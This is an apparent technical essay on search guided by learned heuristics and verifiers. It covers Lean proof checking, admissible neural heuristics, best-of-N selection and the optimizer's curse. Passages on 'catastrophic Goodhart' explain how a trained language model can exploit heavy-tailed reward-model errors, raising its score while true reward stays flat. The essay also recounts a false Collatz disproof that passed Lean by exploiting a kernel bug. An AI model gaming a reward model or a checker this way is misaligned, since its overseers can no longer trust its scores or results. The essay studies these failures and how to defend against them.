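A PRM can give A* a proven upper bound on a solution's learned score, but not on its true reward. If the PRM scores a solution by the product of its step probabilities, each new step cannot raise the product, so the product so far is an upper bound on the final score. A* could use this bound to find the highest-scoring solution with certainty. But it would also be guaranteed to return the candidate the PRM overrates most if that candidate has the highest score.

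The lack of a useful U matters much less when a solution is either right or wrong. A candidate that passes an exact check has the maximum reward of 1, so the program can stop there. Without a better U, it still can't rule out beginnings that can't lead to a solution or conclude that no solution exists. The lack matters more for graded rewards, such as the speed of a program or the brevity of a proof, because the search can't tell how far its best candidate is from the best possible.

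The true measurement R exists for more tasks, but not for all of them:

| Task | Proven optimistic bound on partial candidates | True measurement of finished candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and sliding puzzles | Yes, for example straight-line distance | Yes, the sum of the step costs |
| Formal proofs | Only the trivial one | Yes, a proof checker |
| Computer programs | Usually only the trivial one | In part, since tests cover only the inputs they try |
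| Math problems with a numerical answer | Only the trivial one | Only where someone already knows the answer |
| Advice and essays | Only the trivial one | No, only human or learned judgments |

### Proof checkers as judges

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now write much longer formal proofs in days. Lean's kernel, the part that checks such proofs, tests each step against fixed rules.

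In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Alpöge published only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The result can be trusted without knowing how good Claude's judgment was, because the kernel checks each step the same way regardless of who proposed it or why. If Claude had confidently relied on a false lemma, the kernel would have rejected every attempted proof of that lemma, so the final theorem could not have depended on it. Wrong guidance could not have produced a false theorem, though it could have wasted months of computation or left the conjecture unproved.

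A proof could get around the kernel by adding its conclusion, or something that implies it, as an assumption. Checkers therefore list the assumptions that a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026) found only Lean's three standard axioms in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He also ran all 175,187 files through the kernel again and had a second, independently written kernel check the 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems. Neither kernel reported an error.

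An exact judge without an optimistic bound guarantees that a proof is correct, but not that it is short or otherwise good. The kernel had accepted the original proof, but five days after the release, a version appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

Even a proof checker that people regard as exact is a program that can contain mistakes, and a strong search can find them. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The proof, written with AI assistance, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed a slightly outdated version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

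The remedy was to use several proof checkers and to prove one of them correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, announced four additional kernels. One comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that runs this kernel could still cause an error, so a second version is written in another programming language to guard against them. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

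### Proving the right statement

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but no kernel can check whether the statement means what people think it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake does little harm because nobody will be able to prove a false statement.

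A slip that makes the statement too easy is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the sum equal the target with the requirement that the sum minus the target equal zero. Lean cuts this difference off at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even target from 6 upward, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof because the altered statement is true. The pair added up to the target for only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis checked.

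A gap like this can appear without anyone being dishonest. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did.

The written proof may also differ from the one Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Lean's check still establishes the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The paper also proves that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose into formal language faithfully in every case. But if the formal statement is already right, the translation of the proof doesn't have to be faithful, because any proof the kernel accepts establishes the statement.

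The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical. People had to vet only the statement and its definitions, and machines could check the 17 million lines of code.

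Some theorems need far more definitions to state. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena post, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

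## How close learned heuristics come to admissibility

Bounded-suboptimal search needs an admissible heuristic, which people usually derive by hand or from a simplified version of the problem. A trained network often estimates distances much better, so search could be fast and keep its guarantee on solution quality if the network never overestimated. On some puzzles, researchers have cut overestimates to a few states per million. How well this protects the guarantee depends on how many of the network's estimates have to be right.

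### Why ordinary training produces overestimates

The best-known learned heuristic belongs to DeepCubeA, a program that solves the Rubik's Cube and several other puzzles. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) trained its network on cubes scrambled with 1 to 30 random moves, without needing to know the exact distances to the solved state. For each training state, the program took the network's lowest current estimate among the 12 states one quarter turn away and added 1. Training reduced the squared difference between this target and the network's estimate for the state. The program set the distance of the solved cube to zero, and accurate estimates spread outward from there.

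Squared error penalizes an overestimate as much as an underestimate of the same size. Suppose the network can't distinguish two equally common kinds of state, one 10 moves from the goal and the other 14. The mean, 12, minimizes squared error but is 2 too high for the first kind. An admissible estimate could be at most 10.

Exact training targets don't remove the problem. Agostinelli and colleagues also trained the same network on true distances computed by an optimal solver. It became more accurate for cubes scrambled 20 or more times, but a greedy search that used it did worse on lightly scrambled ones. They suspect the network overestimated how far those cubes were from being solved.

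DeepCubeA's own heuristic was not admissible. Compared with exact distances for 100,000 scrambled cubes, it was too high for 33.2 percent of them, though by more than one move for only 2.6 percent. The program solved all 1,000 test cubes, and 60.3 percent of its solutions were as short as possible. Another 36.4 percent were two moves too long, and 3.3 percent were four.

The excess is always even because every quarter turn changes the cube's parity, so two solutions of the same cube can't differ by an odd number of moves. With plain A*, overestimates of less than two moves would therefore be harmless, since they would be smaller than the gap between the shortest solution length and the next possible one. But DeepCubeA used a weighted search, which multiplied g by 0.6 to save time. This is equivalent to dividing the heuristic by 0.6, so an exact estimate of 12 acts like an estimate of 20.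 Some of the longer solutions may therefore come from the weighting rather than the network's errors.

### A loss that penalizes overestimates

Futuhi and Sturtevant train a network to reproduce an admissible heuristic in less memory. The heuristic is a pattern database, a table of exact distances in a simplified puzzle. One such table covers only the cube's eight corner pieces, which have 88,179,840 arrangements, compared with 4.33 × 10¹⁹ for the whole cube. Any sequence of moves that solves the whole cube also solves the corners, so the stored distance never exceeds the real one. The table takes 44 megabytes, and a similar one for seven of the edge pieces takes 255.

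The distances are whole numbers, so the network can output a probability for each possible value, and the program uses the most probable value as the heuristic. The usual training loss for such a network is cross-entropy, −log p_h, where p_h is the probability of the correct value h. It takes no account of where the rest of the probability goes. Futuhi and Sturtevant's Cross-Entropy Admissibility (CEA) loss does. For one state it is

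−log( Σₖ (k/h)^β pₖ ) − η log p_h, with k running from 1 to h.

The first term is small when most of the probability lies on values no higher than h. The factor (k/h)^β shrinks as k moves further below h, which penalizes the network for giving low values everywhere. Lowering β reduces the penalty for underestimates. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by a small number η, which pulls the estimate toward the exact value.

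Suppose the correct value is 8. Two networks each give 8 a probability of 40 percent, but the first gives the remaining 60 percent to 7 and the second gives it to 9. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the CEA loss is 0.09 for the first network and 0.93 for the second.

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks with both losses on four tables. They also compressed each table to about the size of the network using an older method, which groups entries and keeps only the lowest value in each group, so it never overestimates. The table below compares the results; a higher mean value gives the search better guidance.

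| Pattern database | Overestimates per million, cross-entropy | Overestimates per million, CEA | Mean value, CEA | Mean value, compressed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 2,000 | 0.3 | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| Difference between 6-edge and 4-edge tables | 150,000 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| 7 edges | 14,000 | 20 | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 90,000 | 90 | 6.92 | 6.68 |

The paper's introduction gives an overestimation rate of around one in a million for all the tables. That is about right for the first two rows, but the six-edge network overestimates 90 times as often.

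The corner network is the clearest success. It matches the mean of the full table in less than 2 megabytes, and a search using it generated fewer than half as many states as one using the compressed table. By the reported rate, about 26 values out of 88 million are still too high. Since all the correct values are known, a program could store these exceptions in a short list, which would make the heuristic admissible.

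The reported rates measure how often the network's estimate exceeds the table's value, not the cube's true distance. Because the table usually underestimates that distance, an estimate above the table's value may still be below the true distance. Over all possible cubes, the real rate of overestimation is therefore no higher than the reported one.

However, an error rate weights every entry equally, but some entries matter far more to A*. Only 18 corner arrangements are one turn from solved, and every solution passes through one of them just before the end. A network that overestimated only those 18 would have an error rate of 0.2 per million, lower than the rate in the table, yet every optimal path would contain an overestimate.

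### Safety margins without exact distances

Futuhi and Sturtevant could check every value because they already had the whole table. In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay (2026) tries to learn an admissible heuristic in three steps, without exact distances.

The first is to train as for DeepCubeA but subtract 0.1 from each target, without letting the target fall below a simple admissible heuristic. The second is to multiply the squared error by 100 whenever the estimate is too high. In the example with states 10 and 14 moves from the goal, this lowers the best estimate from 12 to 10.04, which is still slightly too high for the nearer states. The last step is to subtract a fixed safety margin from all the network's estimates. To set the margin, the program scrambles 10,000 puzzles and takes the largest amount by which any estimate exceeds the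 number of scrambling moves.

Sahay proves that the result is admissible if the margin is at least as large as the worst overestimate at any state. But the program can't determine the worst overestimate even among the scrambled puzzles, because random moves can partly cancel. For example, 10 moves may lead to a state only 6 moves from the goal. If the network gives 9 for this state, it overestimates by 3, but the program compares 9 with 10 and adds nothing to the margin. Sahay describes the number of scrambling moves as a conservative stand-in for the true distance, but using it can make the margin too small.

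The better evidence comes from tests against exact distances. Sahay checked all 512 states of 3 × 3 Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbors. The calibrated heuristic never overestimated the distance, while a network trained with ordinary squared error overestimated it for 13.5 percent of states. On the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle, the calibrated heuristic again overestimated none of the test states, while the ordinary network overestimated 34 percent.

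For the 2 × 2 × 2 cube, Sahay compared the estimates with the number of scrambling moves or with the length of solutions found by the calibrated heuristic. Those solutions are sure to be optimal only if the heuristic is admissible, which is what the test is meant to show. This cube has about 3.7 million states, far fewer than the corner table covers, so Sahay could have checked every one.

A heuristic may also overestimate some states even if a test on a sample finds no overestimates. If it overestimated 3 states in 10,000, a test of 10,000 independently drawn states would still have a 5 percent chance of missing them all.

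Most overestimates can be harmless. On the 8-puzzle, the ordinary network overestimated a third of the test states, but A* still found a shortest solution every time. It also expanded fewer states on average with this network than with the calibrated heuristic (11.7 against 13.8).

In some problems, researchers can argue that a learned heuristic is admissible instead of testing whether it is. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, search for short programs that classify behavior, such as whether one mouse is sniffing another. A state is a program with parts missing, and the total cost is the finished program's complexity plus its error rate. To estimate the remaining cost, they fill the gaps with neural networks, train them and measure the resulting error rate. A flexible enough network can imitate any code that might fill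 the gap, so its error rate should be no higher than that of the best finished program. Straight-line distance on a road map is admissible for a similar reason.

The argument assumes that training finds nearly the best network. Shah and colleagues therefore allow the heuristic to exceed the true remaining cost by up to ε, in which case A* returns a program whose cost is within ε of the lowest. The argument doesn't determine ε, which depends on how well the training went.

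### Guarantees that hold with some probability

Ernandes and Gori proposed a weaker requirement than admissibility in 2004. They call a heuristic likely-admissible if, at each state, it avoids overestimating with some probability α. Marom and Rosman (2020), in *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics*, explain that only overestimates on an optimal path can make A* return a suboptimal solution, so if that path has L steps, A* finds an optimal solution with probability at least α^L.

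Multiplying these probabilities assumes that errors at different states are independent. Without that assumption, we can still add the error probabilities, so the probability of at least one overestimate on the path is at most L(1 − α).

Marom and Rosman's network estimates both the distance and its own uncertainty. The program then uses as its heuristic a value that the true distance should exceed with probability α. For example, if the network's estimate is 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the heuristic for α = 0.95 is 46.7. Marom and Rosman tested the method on 100 standard 15-puzzle problems, whose shortest solutions average about 53 moves.

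| Heuristic | α⁵³ | Solved optimally | Average excess cost | States generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.95 | 6.6% | 67.8% | 2.2% | 79 million |
| α = 0.9 | 0.4% | 65.2% | 2.5% | 29 million |
| α = 0.5 | almost 0 | 52.3% | 3.4% | 5.3 million |
| Network trained to give only an estimate | – | 10.9% | 10.8% | 3.1 million |
| Manhattan distance (admissible) | – | 100% | 0% | 363 million |

The measured results are far better than α⁵³, again because most overestimates do no harm. For α⁵³ to reach 90 percent, α would have to be about 0.998. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because Marom and Rosman only approximated the uncertainty and trained on solutions that were not always optimal.

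Caution also slows the search. The search took an average of 75 seconds per problem with α = 0.95, compared with 81 seconds with the Manhattan distance, which adds up how far each tile is from its place and always led to a shortest solution. In a puzzle about sorting a stack of 24 pancakes, the learned heuristic took 365 seconds and found a shortest solution 76 percent of the time, while a handmade admissible heuristic took 0.03 seconds and always found one. Likely-admissible heuristics are therefore mainly of interest where nobody knows a good admissible one.

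In Stern and colleagues' work on probably approximately correct (PAC) heuristic search, the probability applies to the solution. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and the program must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a solution that costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum.

One way to do this is to solve a sample of problems optimally and compare each optimal cost with the heuristic's estimate at the start. Suppose the optimal cost was at least 1.25 times the estimate in 95 percent of the sample. If the estimate for a new problem is 40, its optimal cost is probably at least 50, and a program with a tolerance of 10 percent can accept a solution that costs 55. This method needs only one estimate per problem, but the new problem has to come from the same distribution as the sample.

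### How many training problems a guarantee needs

Learning theory offers guarantees that don't depend on testing a particular heuristic. Sakaue and Oki work out how many training problems it takes before A*'s average performance on them is a reliable guide to its performance on new ones. Their result applies to any measure of performance that lies between 0 and some maximum H, such as the excess cost or the number of expansions.

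Their answer depends on the pseudo-dimension, which measures how many problems a set of heuristics can fit independently of one another. Suppose we choose a threshold for each of N problems, say an excess cost of 0.5. Each problem can fall above or below its threshold, so there are 2^N possible patterns. If every pattern is produced by some heuristic in the set, the set is said to shatter the N problems. We then learn little from a good result on them, because the set is flexible enough to produce any pattern of results. The pseudo-dimension P is the size of the largest collection of problems that the set can shatter.

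We want the average on the training problems to be within ε of the expected performance on new problems, with probability 1 − δ and for all the heuristics at once. It is enough for the number of training problems to be on the order of

(H²/ε²) · ( P log(H/ε) + log(1/δ) ).

Sakaue and Oki let the heuristic take any value at each of the n states. They prove that P for A* is then at most on the order of n² log n, or n log n if the step costs are whole numbers of limited size. They also prove that P is at least on the order of n, by constructing n − 4 graphs on the same states, each with optimal paths of cost 2 and one worse path of cost 3. In each graph, the heuristic value of a different state decides whether A* takes the worse path, so every pattern of good and bad results across the graphs is possible.

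For the Rubik's Cube, n is 4.33 × 10¹⁹. If the goal is always the solved cube, there is only one problem for each starting state, so the formula requires more training problems than exist. DeepCubeA's network was trained on 10 billion examples. With that many solved problems and P equal to n, the bound would still allow an error of about 66,000 times H, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is therefore uninformative, since no error can be larger than H.

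Futuhi and Sturtevant get smaller numbers by restricting the heuristics. If the heuristic depends only on the corners, all cubes with the same corner arrangement share one value, so the number of free values falls from n to m = 88,179,840, and P is at most on the order of m log n. By the same rough calculation, ten billion problems would then reduce the possible error to about a tenth of H. But anyone with the corner table can check all 88 million values, which is much less work than solving ten billion cubes.

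Their other approach uses the size of the network. A network with W weights can't set the values of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states independently, so they can bound P on the order of

LW log(U + ℓ) + W log(ℓ|B|(L + 1)).

Here L is the number of hidden layers, U is the number of units in them, and ℓ is the number of possible heuristic values. B is the set of states that a search with a perfect heuristic encounters. If the goal can vary between problems, n also appears, but only inside the second logarithm, where even n = 4.33 × 10¹⁹ adds about 45.

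The corner network takes up 1.89 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so it has a little under a million weights. By the formula, estimating a measure with a maximum of 20 moves to within one move requires hundreds of millions of solved problems, a large but no longer absurd number, even before we count the layers, constants and logarithms.

Even with enough data, these guarantees concern only an average over problems from the training distribution. Futuhi and Sturtevant also apply the theory to the largest overestimate on an optimal path, which limits the excess cost of a solution. But they bound this overestimate's expected value, which can be small even if the heuristic fails badly on a few problems.

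### Error rates and exposure

Suppose a model makes a bad error, one large enough to change the result, on one state in a million. When the model guides A*, the errors that can spoil the solution are those on one optimal path, which has about 20 states for a typical cube. The chance of at least one bad error there is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰ ≈ 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

When the model is the judge, an error on any candidate can spoil the result. If it compares ten million candidates, the chance of at least one bad error is

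1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

DeepCubeA's searches reached this scale, generating an average of 6.6 million states per cube, so a heuristic with this error rate would make six or seven bad errors in each search. Nearly all of them would be harmless in plain A*, but a judge that compared as many finished candidates would not have that protection.

The difference also affects how much testing is needed. To keep the risk at 1 percent for 20 states, an error rate of 1 in 2,000 is low enough, and about 6,000 error-free test states would establish it with 95 percent confidence. For ten million candidates, the rate would have to be 1 in a billion, and establishing it with the same confidence would take about 3 billion error-free tests.

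These calculations assume that errors are independent. This hardly matters for the 20 states, because the chance of an error is at most 20 in a million however the errors are related. It can matter much more for a judge. If similar candidates always fail together in groups of 1,000, ten million candidates form only 10,000 groups, and the chance of any bad error falls to about 1 percent. The expected number of errors is still ten, because each group that fails adds 1,000 errors.

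The calculations also assume that the model is as accurate on the states that matter as it was in testing. For A*, the test must therefore represent states on optimal paths, including the few close to the goal. The assumption is much harder to satisfy for a judge, because the candidate with the highest score is more likely than a typical one to be overrated.

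## How choosing the highest score selects for error

If a learned verifier's error is small on every candidate, the candidate with the highest score is nearly as good as the best one, however many candidates there are. A small average error does not guarantee this, because the candidate with the highest score is often one that the verifier overrates.

### A bound for any number of candidates

As the calculation for path costs showed, trusting a learned judge costs at most twice its largest error. In terms of reward, suppose the learned score R̂ is always within ε of the true reward R. If x has the highest score in the pool and x* is the best candidate, then

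R(x) ≥ R̂(x) − ε ≥ R̂(x*) − ε ≥ R(x*) − 2ε.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the bound. Adding candidates can only improve x*, so the guaranteed reward never falls as the search continues.

When answers are either right or wrong and ε is below 0.5, every right answer scores above 0.5 and every wrong one below it, so the program returns a right answer whenever the pool contains one. If ε is 0.5 or more, the bound allows a loss of 1, which guarantees nothing. The verifier in the best-of-4 example scored a wrong answer 0.8, so its uniform error was at least 0.8.

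Suppose a verifier gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.01, except for one kind of wrong answer that it scores at 1. If the base model writes this kind of answer once in 10,000 responses, the verifier's average error is about 0.01. Best-of-10 returns one about once in 1,000 problems. Best-of-100,000 returns one on almost every problem.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Errors confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can change the expected true reward of best-of-N by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible rewards. This limit is negligible when N is far below 1/δ and approaches the whole range when N is far above it. Any bound based on average error must therefore weaken as N grows, as the regret bound for best-of-N does.

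The highest score can be badly wrong even when the model has no unusual flaw. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a problem in which a model predicts the outcomes of treatments and is accurate on average, stable and calibrated. In one version, the treatment with the best prediction is predicted to achieve 95 percent of the highest possible outcome, but its actual outcome is zero. Choosing the best prediction favors treatments for which the model is much less accurate than it was on the original data.

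### The optimizer's curse

Errors that are zero on average still inflate the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth 0. Each option's estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because choosing it means choosing the largest error.

The inflation shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which fixed a mistake in the original simulation.

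| Gap between neighboring true values | Average inflation of the highest estimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 0.4, the winning estimate is 0.78 too high on average, but the choice is right half the time, versus a third for a random choice. An inflated score and a bad choice are therefore different problems, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on which one matters to the decision-maker.

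Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate toward a prior average. If all the estimates share the same prior and are equally noisy, the correction moves them all toward that average by the same proportion, so it gives a better estimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which option wins. With a shared prior, the choice can change only if some estimates are noisier than others, because the correction pulls noisier estimates further.

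The same effect can build up during training. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, a method that learns how much future reward each action leads to. Each update uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

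ε (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions and ε = 0.3, the inflation is 0.2. The next update uses the inflated value as a target, so the inflation can spread backward along a sequence of actions. Under worst-case assumptions, learning a 60-step path with five actions and a final reward of 1 requires ε to be below 0.0095. In one robot simulation, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

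### How fast the largest error grows

Errors between −ε and ε can never inflate a score by more than ε. Gaussian errors have no such limit, but the largest of them grows slowly. Let M be the average size of the largest of n errors with standard deviation σ. For any λ > 0, e raised to λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same expression over all n errors, and that sum averages n·e^(λ²σ²/2). Since e^(λM) can't exceed this average (by Jensen's inequality),

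M ≤ (log n)/λ + λσ²/2.

The best choice of λ is √(2 log n)/σ, which gives M ≤ σ√(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. This holds even if the errors are correlated. For independent errors, the bound is also a fair approximation when n is large:

| Number of errors | Average largest error, in units of σ | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
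| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Going from 100 candidates to a million roughly doubles the largest error.

### A predicted limit on useful search

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this growth rate to predict how wide a beam search should be. In their version, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so the program compares n = k² candidates at every step. Their analysis covers one such comparison and assumes that:

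- each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent Gaussian error, with the same standard deviation σ for all candidates
- exactly one candidate is right, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ.

The right candidate's score has no inflation on average, since there is only one such candidate. The best of the wrong scores is inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Dalal and colleagues expect search to help as long as this inflation is smaller than Δ, which gives a largest useful pool of

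n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The value of n̂ is 2.6 when Δ/σ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. The beam widths, rounded down from the square root of n̂, are 1, 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore permits a much wider search. But n̂ is also sensitive to the approximation, which is poor for small pools. When Δ/σ is 2, the average inflation reaches Δ at about 27 wrong candidates, while the approximation gives 7.

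Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared scoring by perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own text (lower is better), with scoring by a PRM trained on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
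|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity, the wider search gained nothing for Qwen and lost 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two models. With the PRM, it gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The choice of scorer clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues inferred the useful widths from the results without measuring Δ or σ. They found no upper limit for the PRM, because width 4 was the widest their budget allowed and gave the best result for every model.

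On 25 questions that Mistral got right with a single sample and wrong at width 4, the wrong solutions consistently had the higher scores. This is weak evidence of harm, since a search that keeps the highest scores will usually end with a higher score whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Why noise alone doesn't make search harmful

The formula for n̂ compares the scores of right and wrong candidates. To find out whether search helps, we need to compare the candidate it picks with a single random sample. In the model of Dalal and colleagues, a random member of the pool is right only once in n times. The exact chance that the highest score belongs to the right candidate is much better:

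| Δ/σ | n̂ | Right choice among 10 (random: 10%) | Right choice among 100 (random: 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 34% | 8% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 67% | 32% |
| 3 | 91 | 90% | 68% |

For Δ/σ = 1, a pool of 100 is far larger than n̂, but choosing by score still picks the right candidate eight times as often as choosing at random. The success rate falls from left to right because the larger pool still contains only one right candidate. If the base model instead gives a right answer 10 percent of the time, the number of right candidates grows with the pool, and accuracy for Δ/σ = 1 rises from 10 percent with one sample to 29 percent with 10, 52 percent with 100 and 70 percent with 1,000.

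Dalal and colleagues call n̂ conservative and accept that search may keep helping beyond it, but they also say they expect it to do harm there. Their model doesn't support that expectation. Suppose candidate a is better than candidate b, but b wins. If their errors were swapped, a would have the error that made b win as well as higher quality, so it would beat b and every other candidate. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the swapped case is just as probable as the original, so a wins at least as often as b.

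The program is therefore more likely to pick a better candidate, and on average its pick is at least as good as a random member of the pool. This holds even if the errors are large or not Gaussian.

The winner's score can be badly inflated while its true quality improves. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) analyzes the case where true quality is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ_G, and the verifier's errors have standard deviation σ_V. The true quality of the winner rises above the average in proportion to

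σ_G² / √(σ_G² + σ_V²).

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 scores is typically about 3.5 above the average score, and half of that excess comes from higher quality. If the errors are three times as large as the differences in quality, only a tenth of the excess comes from quality, but the chosen candidate is still better than average, on average.

Equal, independent noise could therefore make perplexity useless as a guide, but not harmful. The falls for Llama and Mistral may be partly chance, because they are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors if we treat the two widths as independent samples. If the falls are real, perplexity must systematically favor bad steps, perhaps because a model can assign very high probability to a common mistake.

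### Light and heavy tails

Equal, independent noise can still make a very large search pointless if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. An error X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0, which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Gaussian errors are light-tailed, while errors whose probability falls as a power of their size are heavy-tailed.

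To see why this matters, suppose right answers have a true reward of 1, wrong answers have 0, and the base model is right 10 percent of the time. A response with a score of 10 is either a right answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. How much more probable the first explanation is depends on the tail:

| Density of large errors | Chance that a response scoring 10 is right | Chance that a response scoring 100 is right |
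|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Proportional to e^(−x) | 23% | 23% |
| Proportional to 1/x⁴ | 14% | 10% |

With Gaussian errors, an extreme score is strong evidence that an answer is right, because a wrong answer needs one more unit of error to reach the same score, and the larger error is far less probable. If the errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is almost as probable as one of 99, so the score gives almost no information about whether the answer is right, and the chance that it is falls back to 10 percent.

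Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-N when the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it. With Gaussian errors, accuracy never falls as N grows, and with exponential errors it reaches a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, accuracy eventually returns to that of a single sample, so if search helps at first, some finite N is best. The return can be slow. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, accuracy clearly fell for the heaviest tails but not for a distribution with only slightly heavy tails. Accuracy that is still rising at the largest N tested may therefore fall at a larger N.

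Kwa and colleagues mainly study training. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by KL divergence. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. A trained model can behave like the base model almost all the time but, with a tiny probability of about c/t, produce responses that score above t. For a fixed c, as t grows, the average score rises by at least about c while the divergence shrinks to zero. With a large enough c, the average score can reach any level while the true reward stays at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

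### Errors that are worse for bad candidates

The average pick can be worse than a single sample only if the verifier's errors depend on the quality of the answer. The verifier might consistently overrate one kind of wrong answer, as in the example with a score of 1, or its scores might be noisier for wrong answers than for right ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the second case for Gaussian scores. Let right answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The best right score grows roughly as μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n), and the best wrong score as μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). If σ_w is larger, the wrong answers eventually win, even if their mean is lower, and accuracy falls to zero. The two maxima meet at about

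n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ).

This resembles n̂, but with the difference between the two standard deviations in place of σ. When the standard deviations are equal, n* is infinite and accuracy approaches 100 percent. If the means are 3 apart and σ_c is 1, the crossover comes at about 90 candidates for σ_w = 2 and at about 66 million for σ_w = 1.5.

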